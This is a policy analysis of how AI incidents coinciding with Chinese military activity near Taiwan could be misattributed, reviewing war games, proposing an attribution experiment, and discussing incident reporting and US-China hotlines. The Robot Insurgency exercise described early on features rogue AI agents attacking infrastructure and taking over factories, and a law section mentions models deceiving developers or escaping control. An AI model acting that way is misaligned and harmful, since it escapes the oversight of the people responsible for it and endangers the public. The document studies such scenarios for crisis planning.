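RAND ran four two-hour sessions of its Robot Insurgency exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players listed in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Officials took all eleven places in the fourth session but only one of the twelve in the third.

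Players first learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. They also heard reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories.

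Before they knew this, players in every session discussed who the culprit might be. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would require moves to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before it spread. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. Players saw the military response as incompatible with the cooperative ones, since Washington could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for technical help.

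This is unusually direct evidence that a mistake about the cause of an AI event could send American forces towards Taiwan. The published scenario doesn't even include a Chinese exercise near the island. But players received a list of possible responses from their imaginary staffs, and RAND slightly changed the list and the scenario between sessions. Someone at RAND may therefore have suggested pre-empting China before any player did.

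The players were also describing what they would do if they knew that China was responsible. RAND's report summarises notes of their discussions and does not give the number of groups that would have sent forces while the culprit was still unknown. But players did say that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. In the example week, a one-in-twenty chance of sabotage may not calm a minister who is wondering whether a second site will go offline on Thursday.

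Real officials have sometimes been more restrained than these players expected to be. When American agencies found the Volt Typhoon hackers inside power and water networks, they issued public warnings and, with a court's approval, removed malicious software from hundreds of routers, though those intrusions had not killed anyone.

Players also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the emergency, and asked for ways to deter it. In the example week, Washington might send ships for this purpose while its investigators still thought the outage was an accident. That could cause trouble, because Beijing would see the ships without knowing what the investigators thought.

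### Claims about AGI

The scenario in Two Moonshots, an exercise RAND ran six times, resembles Wednesday's announcement more than Tuesday's outage. Players first read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

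According to Predd and colleagues, players felt they had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Their sense of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI. Players who expected a first-mover advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China, while those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

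Belief in a first-mover advantage may not cause aggressive advice, since someone who already wants to confront China also has a reason to find the first-mover argument convincing. To find out, RAND would have had to tell some groups that the advantage would last and others that it would fade, and then compare their advice. The aggressive responses would also have bypassed the government's usual procedures, which is worrying because those procedures give officials time to check whether the company's claim is true.

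RAND also ran six sessions of Cyber Surprise, in which players faced a sudden Chinese lead in AI for cyber operations. Viral Uplift, a later scenario in the series, dealt with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus and had 119 participants in ten sessions (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). The four scenarios total 26 sessions, but RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run "hundreds" of such simulations. The center's unpublished notes might already show how often groups blame China, if the note-takers recorded decisions in a comparable way.

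That was not the main purpose of the series, which RAND's Girven describes as injecting "structured feedback into a policy domain that is still largely speculative". The exercises work well for finding out which facts officials would ask for and which plans they lack. They work less well for studying how governments misread each other, because the organisers script China's moves in advance. A two-player format like that of RAND's game Breakwater could show more about this, since each player has to interpret what another person has just done.

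### Exercises by other organisers

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, held a single-session crisis exercise alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Some participants played foreign governments, including China's. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how players began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading laboratory might have lost control of an AI system. They then saw signs of foreign interference, followed by the possibility that China had discovered AGI. The scenario is close to this report's example week, but without the Chinese military exercises.

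The institute did not publish the number of players or any measure of what they decided. Its account is mainly useful as evidence of how unprepared people felt. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

RAND has also run exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis in which governments had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share, as they would after Tuesday's outage, and international negotiations were too slow.

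Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible AI futures, has a longer record: its facilitators oversaw 43 games in four years. They describe races to build powerful AI as destabilising, international agreements as common but fragile, and cybersecurity as critical. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the direction of a game. These patterns are more convincing than the results of a single session, but they are the facilitators' impressions of games that each developed differently. We cannot tell from them how often an outage led players to suspect sabotage.

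### Exercises with a crisis over Taiwan

On 21 July 2026 CSIS ran a closed war game for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. The players had to consider what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its cyber abilities, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). The scenario was set in summer 2027 and began with a huge PLA exercise around Taiwan. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that players could not tell whether the PLA exercise was coercion, a blockade or preparation for an invasion.

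In a CSIS exercise, Beijing was played by Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes three rounds. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days, then attacked the ports again along with logistics software and IT services, and finally attacked the AI-enabled software used to schedule and route cargo. CSIS concluded that Beijing could slow an American deployment while keeping its intentions ambiguous.

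The scoring rule helped the attacker. If each side had 30 tokens and the defenders put three on every target, an attacker who put six on each of five targets would win all five. The legislators tried to defend a broad range of targets, so some of the agent's success may reflect the game's scoring more than Chinese strategy.

The game also did little to test whether people would blame China for an accident, because the organisers told players that American intelligence suspected Chinese hackers. The agent's preference for ports fits the argument that a China about to attack Taiwan would have better targets than a training run, but the ten targets it could choose from included no training runs or AI data centres.

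Michael McCaul, the former committee chairman who led the members taking part, said afterwards that this was the time "to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race". CSIS published no record of what players thought beforehand, so it is hard to know whether the exercise affected his view.

Taiwan held a much larger exercise in mid-2026. More than 370 government and military officials faced a simulated Chinese blockade and a strong earthquake at once, according to AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026). In the scenario, Beijing used the earthquake to spread chaos, which was followed by hijacked broadcasts, sabotage, a run on the banks and finally an invasion. The earthquake was a true coincidence, but it is one of the few disasters that nobody would suspect China of causing. A power failure at a laboratory would be a harder test because officials would also have to judge whether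 China was responsible.

### Hoover's experiment with an AI weapon

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a game that comes much closer to a controlled experiment. According to *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024), it was played from August 2023 to November 2024 by people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 214 players in 48 teams.

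Every team read that the PLA had held a large exercise in June 2026 that appeared to simulate an invasion of Taiwan. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier group, and boats from China's maritime militia were harassing it. Teams had to advise the president whether to use a new AI defence system that could choose targets and fire by itself. Hoover randomly varied how accurate the system had been in tests (70–85% or 95–99%) and how well its crew was trained.

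In the second half, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had fired on the militia boats and caused many casualties. Hoover then gave each team one of two Chinese reactions. In the milder version, Beijing condemned the attack but called for calm, and its boats withdrew, though the PLA announced another exercise. In the more threatening version, Xi had said in a secret speech that the time was ripe for reunification, and Beijing was asserting control over Taiwan's seas and airspace.

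The Chinese reaction changed what teams chose to do. The system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. If the teams were evenly divided, each comparison had 24 teams on either side, enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 60% in the share choosing an action, but often too few to detect a smaller rise. The AI's accuracy may therefore have had some effect that the results didn't show.

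In this game, China's conduct made more difference than technical facts about the AI, so it is plausible that Chinese exercises near Taiwan would affect how people interpret an outage the next day. But the evidence is indirect, because every team knew that an American weapon had misfired and didn't have to work out who was responsible. The two Chinese reactions also differed in several ways, and the secret speech alone might explain the result.

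Teams that acted aggressively in the first half of the exercise had a 94% chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 65% for teams that began with a de-escalatory choice. Early aggression may have committed teams to more of it, or the hawkish teams may have been hawkish throughout. The measure of aggression is also very broad, since it includes gathering foreign intelligence.

The table shows which of these exercises combined an AI event with a PLA exercise.

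| Exercise | Published runs | AI event | PLA exercise near Taiwan | Did players know who was responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Cyberattack by AI agents | None described | Not in the first half |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Chinese AGI programme, then an American AGI claim | None described | Yes, but not whether the claims were true |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 1 | Possible loss of control, then possible Chinese AGI | None described | No |
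| CSIS | 1 | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Yes | They were told that China was suspected |
| AI Gone Awry | 48 teams | Misfire by an American AI weapon | Yes, for every team | Yes |

None of these crisis exercises tested the same AI event with and without a PLA exercise, and no known published crisis exercise has done so.

### Written scenarios are arguments

Some of the best-known accounts of AI and Taiwan are not exercises. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China steals an American AI model, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. RAND's *Mushroom Cloud Computing* also links an AI milestone to Taiwan.

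A written scenario can be very useful because its writers have to say what would happen at each step, so readers can object to a particular one. But the writers also decide what every government does, so the story is not evidence that real officials would behave that way. RAND has published eight scenarios about AGI with very different outcomes. In one, "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI. A reader could cite that story to argue that an AI accident would bring governments together, or cite *AI 2027* to argue that an AI crisis would push them towards war.

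Detailed stories can also seem more probable than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. A story in which an AI breakthrough leads to a blockade of Taiwan can have the same effect, because the breakthrough supplies a reason for the blockade.

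### How far to trust the exercises

A result can appear in every session partly by luck. If only half of all groups would raise a particular concern, there is still a one in sixteen chance that four out of four would raise it. The sessions are also not fully independent, since they share organisers and many of the players work in the same small field.

Most of the players in these exercises were American, but some of the officials whose reactions matter most in the example week are in Beijing and Taipei. An American playing a Chinese official will probably act on American beliefs about China. If those beliefs are wrong, more sessions with similar players will not reveal the error.

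Exercises are also limited because the organisers script the facts. In Robot Insurgency, players learned who was responsible after one imaginary week. Investigators of the 1998 intrusions described earlier took about three weeks to find out, and India's ministers never agreed on the cause of the Mumbai blackout. Players who expect the organisers to reveal the answer may find it easier to wait than officials who fear they will never get one.

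The effect of having no real stakes is harder to judge. Players know that nobody will die, which might make them reckless, but a former official may play cautiously to avoid starting an imaginary war in front of colleagues. There is no good reason to assume that these effects cancel out.

Games can nonetheless be right about important things. In September 1964, a month after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, senior American officials took part in SIGMA II-64, a Pentagon war game about Vietnam. It suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not stop the war in the South and that the United States would be drawn into committing more troops. Both proved true. But historians remember SIGMA partly because it was right, and nobody has kept a full count of the games that were wrong.

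The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop American crisis games, valued them because people cannot list things that would never occur to them. Robot Insurgency was useful in this way because it exposed a conflict between two sensible responses, but it cannot show how often groups would choose either one.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament in which three AI models played 21 simulated nuclear crises, with more than 300 turns in all. Researchers could run thousands of such games, but the results would show how models behave, which may differ from how officials behave.

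Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the Hoover game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were less like people by this measure. When the researchers described all the players on a team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another.

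Today's models are far stronger than those and may be much better at playing a part, but researchers would still have to compare them with people before relying on the results. CSIS thinks its exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but nobody can confirm that without knowing what Beijing would have done. Organisers could more safely use AI players to find confusing wording in a scenario before people play it.

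### An experiment that would test the coincidence

An experiment could test whether the presence of a Chinese fleet makes people more likely to blame China for the same accident. Researchers would need to assign groups at random to four versions of one scenario.

| | Ordinary PLA activity near Taiwan | Unannounced fleet of about 100 ships |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site was training a leading AI model | 40 groups | 40 groups |
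| The site was running ordinary business software | 40 groups | 40 groups |

The power failure, the financial loss and the company's public statement would be the same in all four versions. If the fleet raised suspicion only when the site was training AI, something about AI would be causing the suspicion. If it raised suspicion equally when the site was running ordinary software, people would probably blame China for almost any large outage that week. Both military versions should mention the PLA, because just mentioning Taiwan might make players think of sabotage.

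Each session would have five steps:

1. Groups read about the outage and learn how many similar outages there were in the past year.
2. Each player privately estimates the chances of an accident, Chinese sabotage and sabotage by somebody else. The group then agrees on its own estimate.
3. Groups read the military briefing, which includes how often fleets of that size deploy, and estimate again.
4. They choose a first response from a fixed list that includes asking the company for its logs, contacting Beijing, accusing China in public and sending ships.
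5. They learn that engineers have found a burnt-out transformer, and give a final estimate.

A group would count as blaming China if, in the third step, it put the probability of Chinese sabotage above 50%. The organisers should publish this rule before the first session so that they cannot adjust it to suit the results. Although RAND sensibly improves its scenarios between sessions, the organisers should not do so here, because the effect of any change could be mistaken for an effect of the fleet.

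The estimates would also show whether groups were overreacting. Some increase in suspicion is reasonable, but on the earlier assumptions the presence of a fleet this size should multiply the odds of a hostile cause by at most about 10. Suppose a group moves from 10% to 70% after reading about the ships. Its odds rise from 1:9 to 7:3, a factor of 21, about twice what the timing could justify. The final estimate would show whether suspicion falls once there is an ordinary explanation, or whether groups begin to suspect that someone damaged the transformer.

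The number of groups depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose 20% of groups blame China without the fleet and 50% do so with it. A standard approximation for the number needed in each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.5. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing an effect that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × 0.41 ÷ 0.09, or about 36 groups for each version. A slightly stricter formula gives 39, so 40 is a sensible target. With six groups in each version, as many as RAND used for Two Moonshots, a standard test would detect an effect this large less than 4% of the time.

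It is harder to show that the fleet matters more when AI is involved. Suppose the fleet raises the share of groups blaming China from 20% to 50% at the AI site and has no effect at the ordinary one. Detecting that difference would require about 64 groups in each version. If the fleet had half as much effect at the ordinary site, raising the share from 20% to 35%, each version would need about 280 groups.

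Even the smaller experiment would need 800 people, in 160 groups of five. Hoover's game ran for about 15 months and produced published results for 48 teams. At that pace, 160 groups would take more than four years. RAND's two-hour format would help, and several institutes could share the work if they used exactly the same materials.

It would be cheaper to start by giving the same briefings to individuals. In group experiments, Kertzer and his colleagues found that groups were not much better than individuals at avoiding hawkish biases, so individual answers should be a reasonable first guide. An online study could recruit 280 people for each version, or 1,120 in all, which would be enough to test whether AI makes the difference. Few participants would be senior officials, so the organisers should repeat the study with a smaller group of officials before applying the results to governments.

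The experiment should also include people outside the United States. Players in Taipei could receive almost the same briefing. Chinese players would be told that a Chinese laboratory had lost power while an American carrier group was exercising in the South China Sea, and the organisers would count how many blamed Washington.

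## Choosing the first response and talking to the other side

Officials have to respond on Tuesday evening of the example week, long before engineers can tell them why the American site lost power. Some steps take little effort and are easy to undo, such as asking the laboratory to save its logs. Others, such as sending warships or accusing China, would alarm Beijing or commit Washington to one explanation. The adviser has to decide how much evidence each step needs and whom to tell before taking it.

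### How sure a government must be before it acts

Decision theory offers a simple rule that weighs two mistakes against each other. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss that acting would avoid if the attack is real. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L)

The table applies this to three of the earlier estimates of the chance that Tuesday's outage had a hostile cause. With a prior of 1 in 100, that chance is at most 1.5% with a routine patrol nearby, about 5% with Monday's fleet at sea, and at most 17% with a large exercise. The costs are invented, and only the ratio between C and L matters.

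| Action | C | L | Act above | At 1.5% | At 5% | At 17% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolating the networks of other AI sites for a day | 1 | 49 | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moving important work to backup sites | 1 | 9 | 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Mobilizing forces | 4 | 1 | 80% | No | No | No |

The answers are sensitive to the assumed costs and losses. If isolating networks cost three times as much, the threshold would be about 6% and the adviser would leave them connected on Wednesday. If it cost ten times as much, the threshold would be almost exactly 17%, too close to the highest estimate for the rule to give a clear answer. Mobilizing looks unjustified in the table because its 80% threshold rests on the assumption that Washington would gain little by starting a few days early. If the loss avoided were 20 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 17%.

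People can also easily put the wrong probability into the rule. The chance that somebody sabotaged an American data centre is relevant to protecting other data centres, but the decision to mobilize forces depends on the chance that China is about to attack Taiwan. After the checks on shore, the adviser put that chance at about 0.4% for an invasion and 1.7% for a blockade. If engineers found an intruder's login, the estimate for sabotage would jump to 53%, but the estimate for a blockade would hardly change.

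Taipei can reasonably reach a different decision from Washington on the same evidence. If Taiwan's government thinks an early call-up would avoid a loss 50 times as large as its cost, it should act once the chance of a blockade reaches about 2%. A 1.7% chance is just below that, so a small piece of bad news from the Chinese coast should be enough to change its decision.

The rule leaves out two things. First, mobilizing might provoke the attack it is meant to counter. If it added a 1% chance of a war rated 1,000 on the same scale, C would rise from 4 to 14 and the threshold from 80% to 93%. Second, the rule treats each decision as if it were the only one. A government that isolates networks whenever its estimate reaches 5% will do so needlessly about 19 times out of 20. Those false alarms are worth accepting on these figures, but only if site operators keep obeying the order after them.

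### The first six hours, the first day and the first three days

Times in this table are measured from when the site loses power on Tuesday. A step helps under every explanation if it would be worth taking whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

| Step | Reversible? | Will Beijing see it? | Helps under every explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First six hours** | | | |
| Ask the laboratory to copy its logs and keep the broken parts | Yes, at the price of a slower restart | No | Yes |
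| Ask other large AI sites to look for intruders and save offline copies of their models | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Tell Taipei privately how Washington reads the ships | No, but it promises nothing | Perhaps, through spying or a leak | Yes |
| **First day** | | | |
| Announce that the cause is unknown and when the next update will come | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call Beijing about the ships and the outage | No | Yes | Mostly; a guilty government would learn what Washington knows |
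| Isolate the control networks of other AI sites | Within hours | In part | No, it is wasted after an accident |
| **First three days** | | | |
| Publish an estimate of the cause, with a confidence level | Only with some embarrassment | Yes | Yes, if the evidence supports it |
| Send more ships and aircraft towards Taiwan | In days, though the alarm lasts longer | Yes | No |
| Call up reserves (Taipei) | Slowly and expensively | Yes | No |
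| Accuse China | Hardly | Yes | No |

The private steps come first, partly because logs disappear quickly and partly because these steps give Beijing nothing to interpret. Isolating networks comes after the call to Beijing, because an unexplained disconnection might look like preparation for an American cyberattack and an hour's delay does little harm. If the call goes unanswered for an hour, Washington can send the explanation in writing and isolate the networks.

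A small disconnection is also easier to explain than a large one. The equipment most worth protecting on Wednesday is the power and cooling controls at the other large AI sites. A burnt-out transformer is no reason to take military commands offline or raise the alert level in the Pacific. If officials want to do those things because of the ships, they should tell Beijing that the ships are the reason. Otherwise, an analyst there may count every precaution as a separate warning.

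President Lyndon Johnson dealt with a similar problem on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, and an American carrier launched aircraft to help the ship. Soviet officers watching the Mediterranean could have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Nobody can show that the message prevented a clash, but it gave Moscow an explanation it could check by watching the planes.

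By Friday the site inspection should have made sabotage look much more likely or much less likely. If engineers have found only a burnt-out transformer, the estimated probability of sabotage is below the 2% threshold and the other sites can reconnect. If they have found an intruder, Washington should keep the sites isolated and move important work to backups, but even that is not a reason to send an aircraft carrier.

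### No-regret steps as policy

No-regret steps help whichever explanation is true, but several of the best are possible only if someone has prepared them months earlier. Frelinger and Mueller apply the same idea to AGI as a whole, without trying to win the race or slow it.

Officials in the European exercises run by Shamir and colleagues wanted thresholds agreed in advance for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without these thresholds, the officials spent their time debating what they were facing. They also lacked a basic review of which power, water and government systems were most exposed, so they could not decide which to protect first. This evidence comes from the impressions of fifteen to twenty officials in each of three sessions, with no comparison group that had thresholds. But a cabinet would probably struggle to choose sensible values for C and L under time pressure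 while military exercises were under way.

Some measures that people call no-regret are expensive insurance. An offline copy of a half-trained model needs only storage, but a spare site that could take over a run on 100,000 chips would need billions of dollars' worth of extra chips. A laboratory that owned those chips would probably use them for something else. A government could spend less by arranging for laboratories to lend each other capacity in an emergency, though competitors may refuse to run their unfinished models on each other's machines.

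### What laboratories must report, and how fast

Two American state laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred.

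These deadlines are too slow for the example week. If the laboratory decided on Wednesday afternoon that it had a reportable incident, New York would hear by Saturday afternoon, a day after the three governments had made their decisions. California would hear about Tuesday's events by the Wednesday two weeks later.

The definitions are a bigger problem. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model resulting in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in ways that make catastrophe more likely. It covers tampering with or stealing a model only if someone is hurt or killed. Sabotage that ruined a training run but injured nobody would probably not have to be reported, and neither would a fire in an electrical transformer. Neither law applies to the Chinese laboratory behind Wednesday's announcement.

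Legislators wrote the laws to make companies answerable for dangerous models and to let the state see trends, not to warn of crises, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. The electricity industry already gives such warnings faster. American utilities have one hour to tell the Department of Energy about a cyberattack that interrupts the grid, and six hours for one that might have interrupted it.

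AI laboratories could agree to something similar. It would be better for them to report only when a whole site loses power or a leading training run stays down for more than six hours, since the largest runs stop dozens of times a day. If the large American sites have about three outages a year between them, as estimated earlier, the first trigger would lead to about three telephone calls a year. The caller would need to say only when the power failed, whether the run had already stopped, and whether anyone had found an unfamiliar login. The laboratory would want the government to promise to keep these details secret, and the government should agree.

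### What to say in public

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording. A minister who calls sabotage "a serious possibility" will leave Beijing and investors to guess the odds.

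American intelligence agencies now distinguish the *likelihood* of an event from their *confidence* in that judgment, which depends on how good the evidence is. Their standard scale uses "very unlikely" for 5–20% and "almost no chance" for 1–5%. The adviser's 5% estimate for sabotage is on the boundary between the two, and confidence in it should be low because it comes almost entirely from an assumed prior and the dates of a deployment.

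A plain public statement on Wednesday could therefore read: "The outage was probably an accident. We think sabotage is very unlikely, but our confidence is low because inspectors have not finished examining the electrical equipment. We will give an update at noon on Thursday." Some headlines will still say that the government has not ruled out sabotage. But saying nothing is risky too, as the cryptography scare of December 2026 showed. The officials in the European exercises also found that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. Other data-centre operators, for example, would benefit from knowing which transformer model had failed.

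President Biden made a statement of this kind on 15 November 2022. An explosion had killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near Ukraine, during a large Russian missile attack. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a member of NATO. Ukraine's president also blamed Russia. Within hours Biden said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile, and the Associated Press withdrew its story. Biden had radar data, which an adviser assessing a data-centre outage would not have.

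Early accusations can be hard to withdraw. When bombs killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spain's government blamed the Basque group ETA, and the United Nations Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day. By that evening investigators had evidence pointing to Islamist militants, but the government continued to treat ETA as the main suspect. Many voters concluded that the government was hiding something, and it lost an election three days after the attack. Other things also influenced the vote, including anger over the Iraq war.

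A smaller case is closer to the example week. In November 2011 a water pump failed in Illinois, and a state intelligence centre found that somebody had logged in to its control system from Russia five months earlier. The centre's report treated the failure as a cyberattack, and the story soon reached the newspapers. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. A contractor had logged in while on holiday in Russia because the water company had asked for his help. Nobody had phoned him, although his name was in the logs beside the Russian address.

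### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone line since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008. The militaries also meet regularly. At the Shanghai talks in November 2026, officers from both countries reviewed how well the two sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Those rules help captains who meet at sea, but they don't cover the reasons a fleet has sailed.

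A 2014 memorandum between the two defence ministries was meant to deal with that problem by having each notify the other of major military activities. It is voluntary and has not stopped China from holding large unannounced deployments near Taiwan. European states went much further after the Cold War. Under the Vienna Document, they must give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. Russia said its 2017 Zapad exercise involved 12,700 troops, just under the limit for observers, but Western governments thought the real number was far higher.

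A rule can be useful even if states break it, because the breach is evidence. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the Russian build-up on its border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours, and invaded less than two weeks later. China has made no such promise about the waters around Taiwan, so its silence about Monday's ships is very weak evidence. An agreement to announce the dates of any deployment of more than, say, 50 ships would change that. Beijing would probably refuse, because it regards Taiwan as an internal matter and may want the uncertainty.

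When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a further agreement, a memorandum on crisis communication, "as soon as possible" (China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). At talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, officials discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)). China's defence ministry described the aim as avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation" (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026)). The two sides had still not signed a text in mid-November. The Russian magazine *Profile*, summarising a South China Morning Post report, attributed the slow progress to disagreements inside the American administration.

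### The AI incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). In the same collection, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may increasingly see system failures as "hostile intent", because malfunctions will be harder to tell from attacks. Xiao therefore wants stronger communication about major AI incidents. Xiao describes the danger much as American specialists do, which is encouraging, though Xiao does not speak for the PLA.

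In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House uses the president's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". Days earlier, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had described a proposal for notices about AI incidents that threaten national security, and named mistrust as an obstacle.

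The channel was still under development seven weeks later. In remarks released on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models. But he gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

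The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

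The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would not help much in the example week, because humans make all the mistakes that week.

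An adviser should not count on the incident channel, which has not opened yet. When it does, the governments will still have to decide what belongs in it. Bessent's description would cover a model that escaped its developer's control, but it might not cover a power cut that stopped a training run, and a laboratory's boast is not an incident. The most useful message in the example week would be "One of our sites has lost power, we think it is a fault, and we are disconnecting some others while we check." Washington could send that on Tuesday night only if the laboratory had already told it what happened, so the channel depends on faster domestic reporting.

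### Calls that nobody answered

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Chinese officials have been hard to reach at other tense moments too. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks, and Politico reported that senior Chinese officers were not returning the Pentagon's calls. High-level military contact resumed only in December 2023, in a call with Liu Zhenli, a Chinese officer whom the party has since expelled.

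Beijing has reasons for not answering. Officers may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has agreed a position, which can take days. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show displeasure. And some Chinese officials think the US military would take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China if hotlines were reliable.

An unanswered call is therefore poor evidence of an attack. Suppose Beijing ignores half of all calls in an ordinary dispute and 80% when it is preparing to attack. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so an unanswered call would raise the estimated probability of a blockade from 1.7% to only 2.7%. An official who has tried to get through for three hours will probably think the silence means much more than that.

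Calls have sometimes gone through when they mattered. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that no attack was coming. Milley later testified that the defence secretary had directed the effort to reassure China. It helped that the two men already knew each other.

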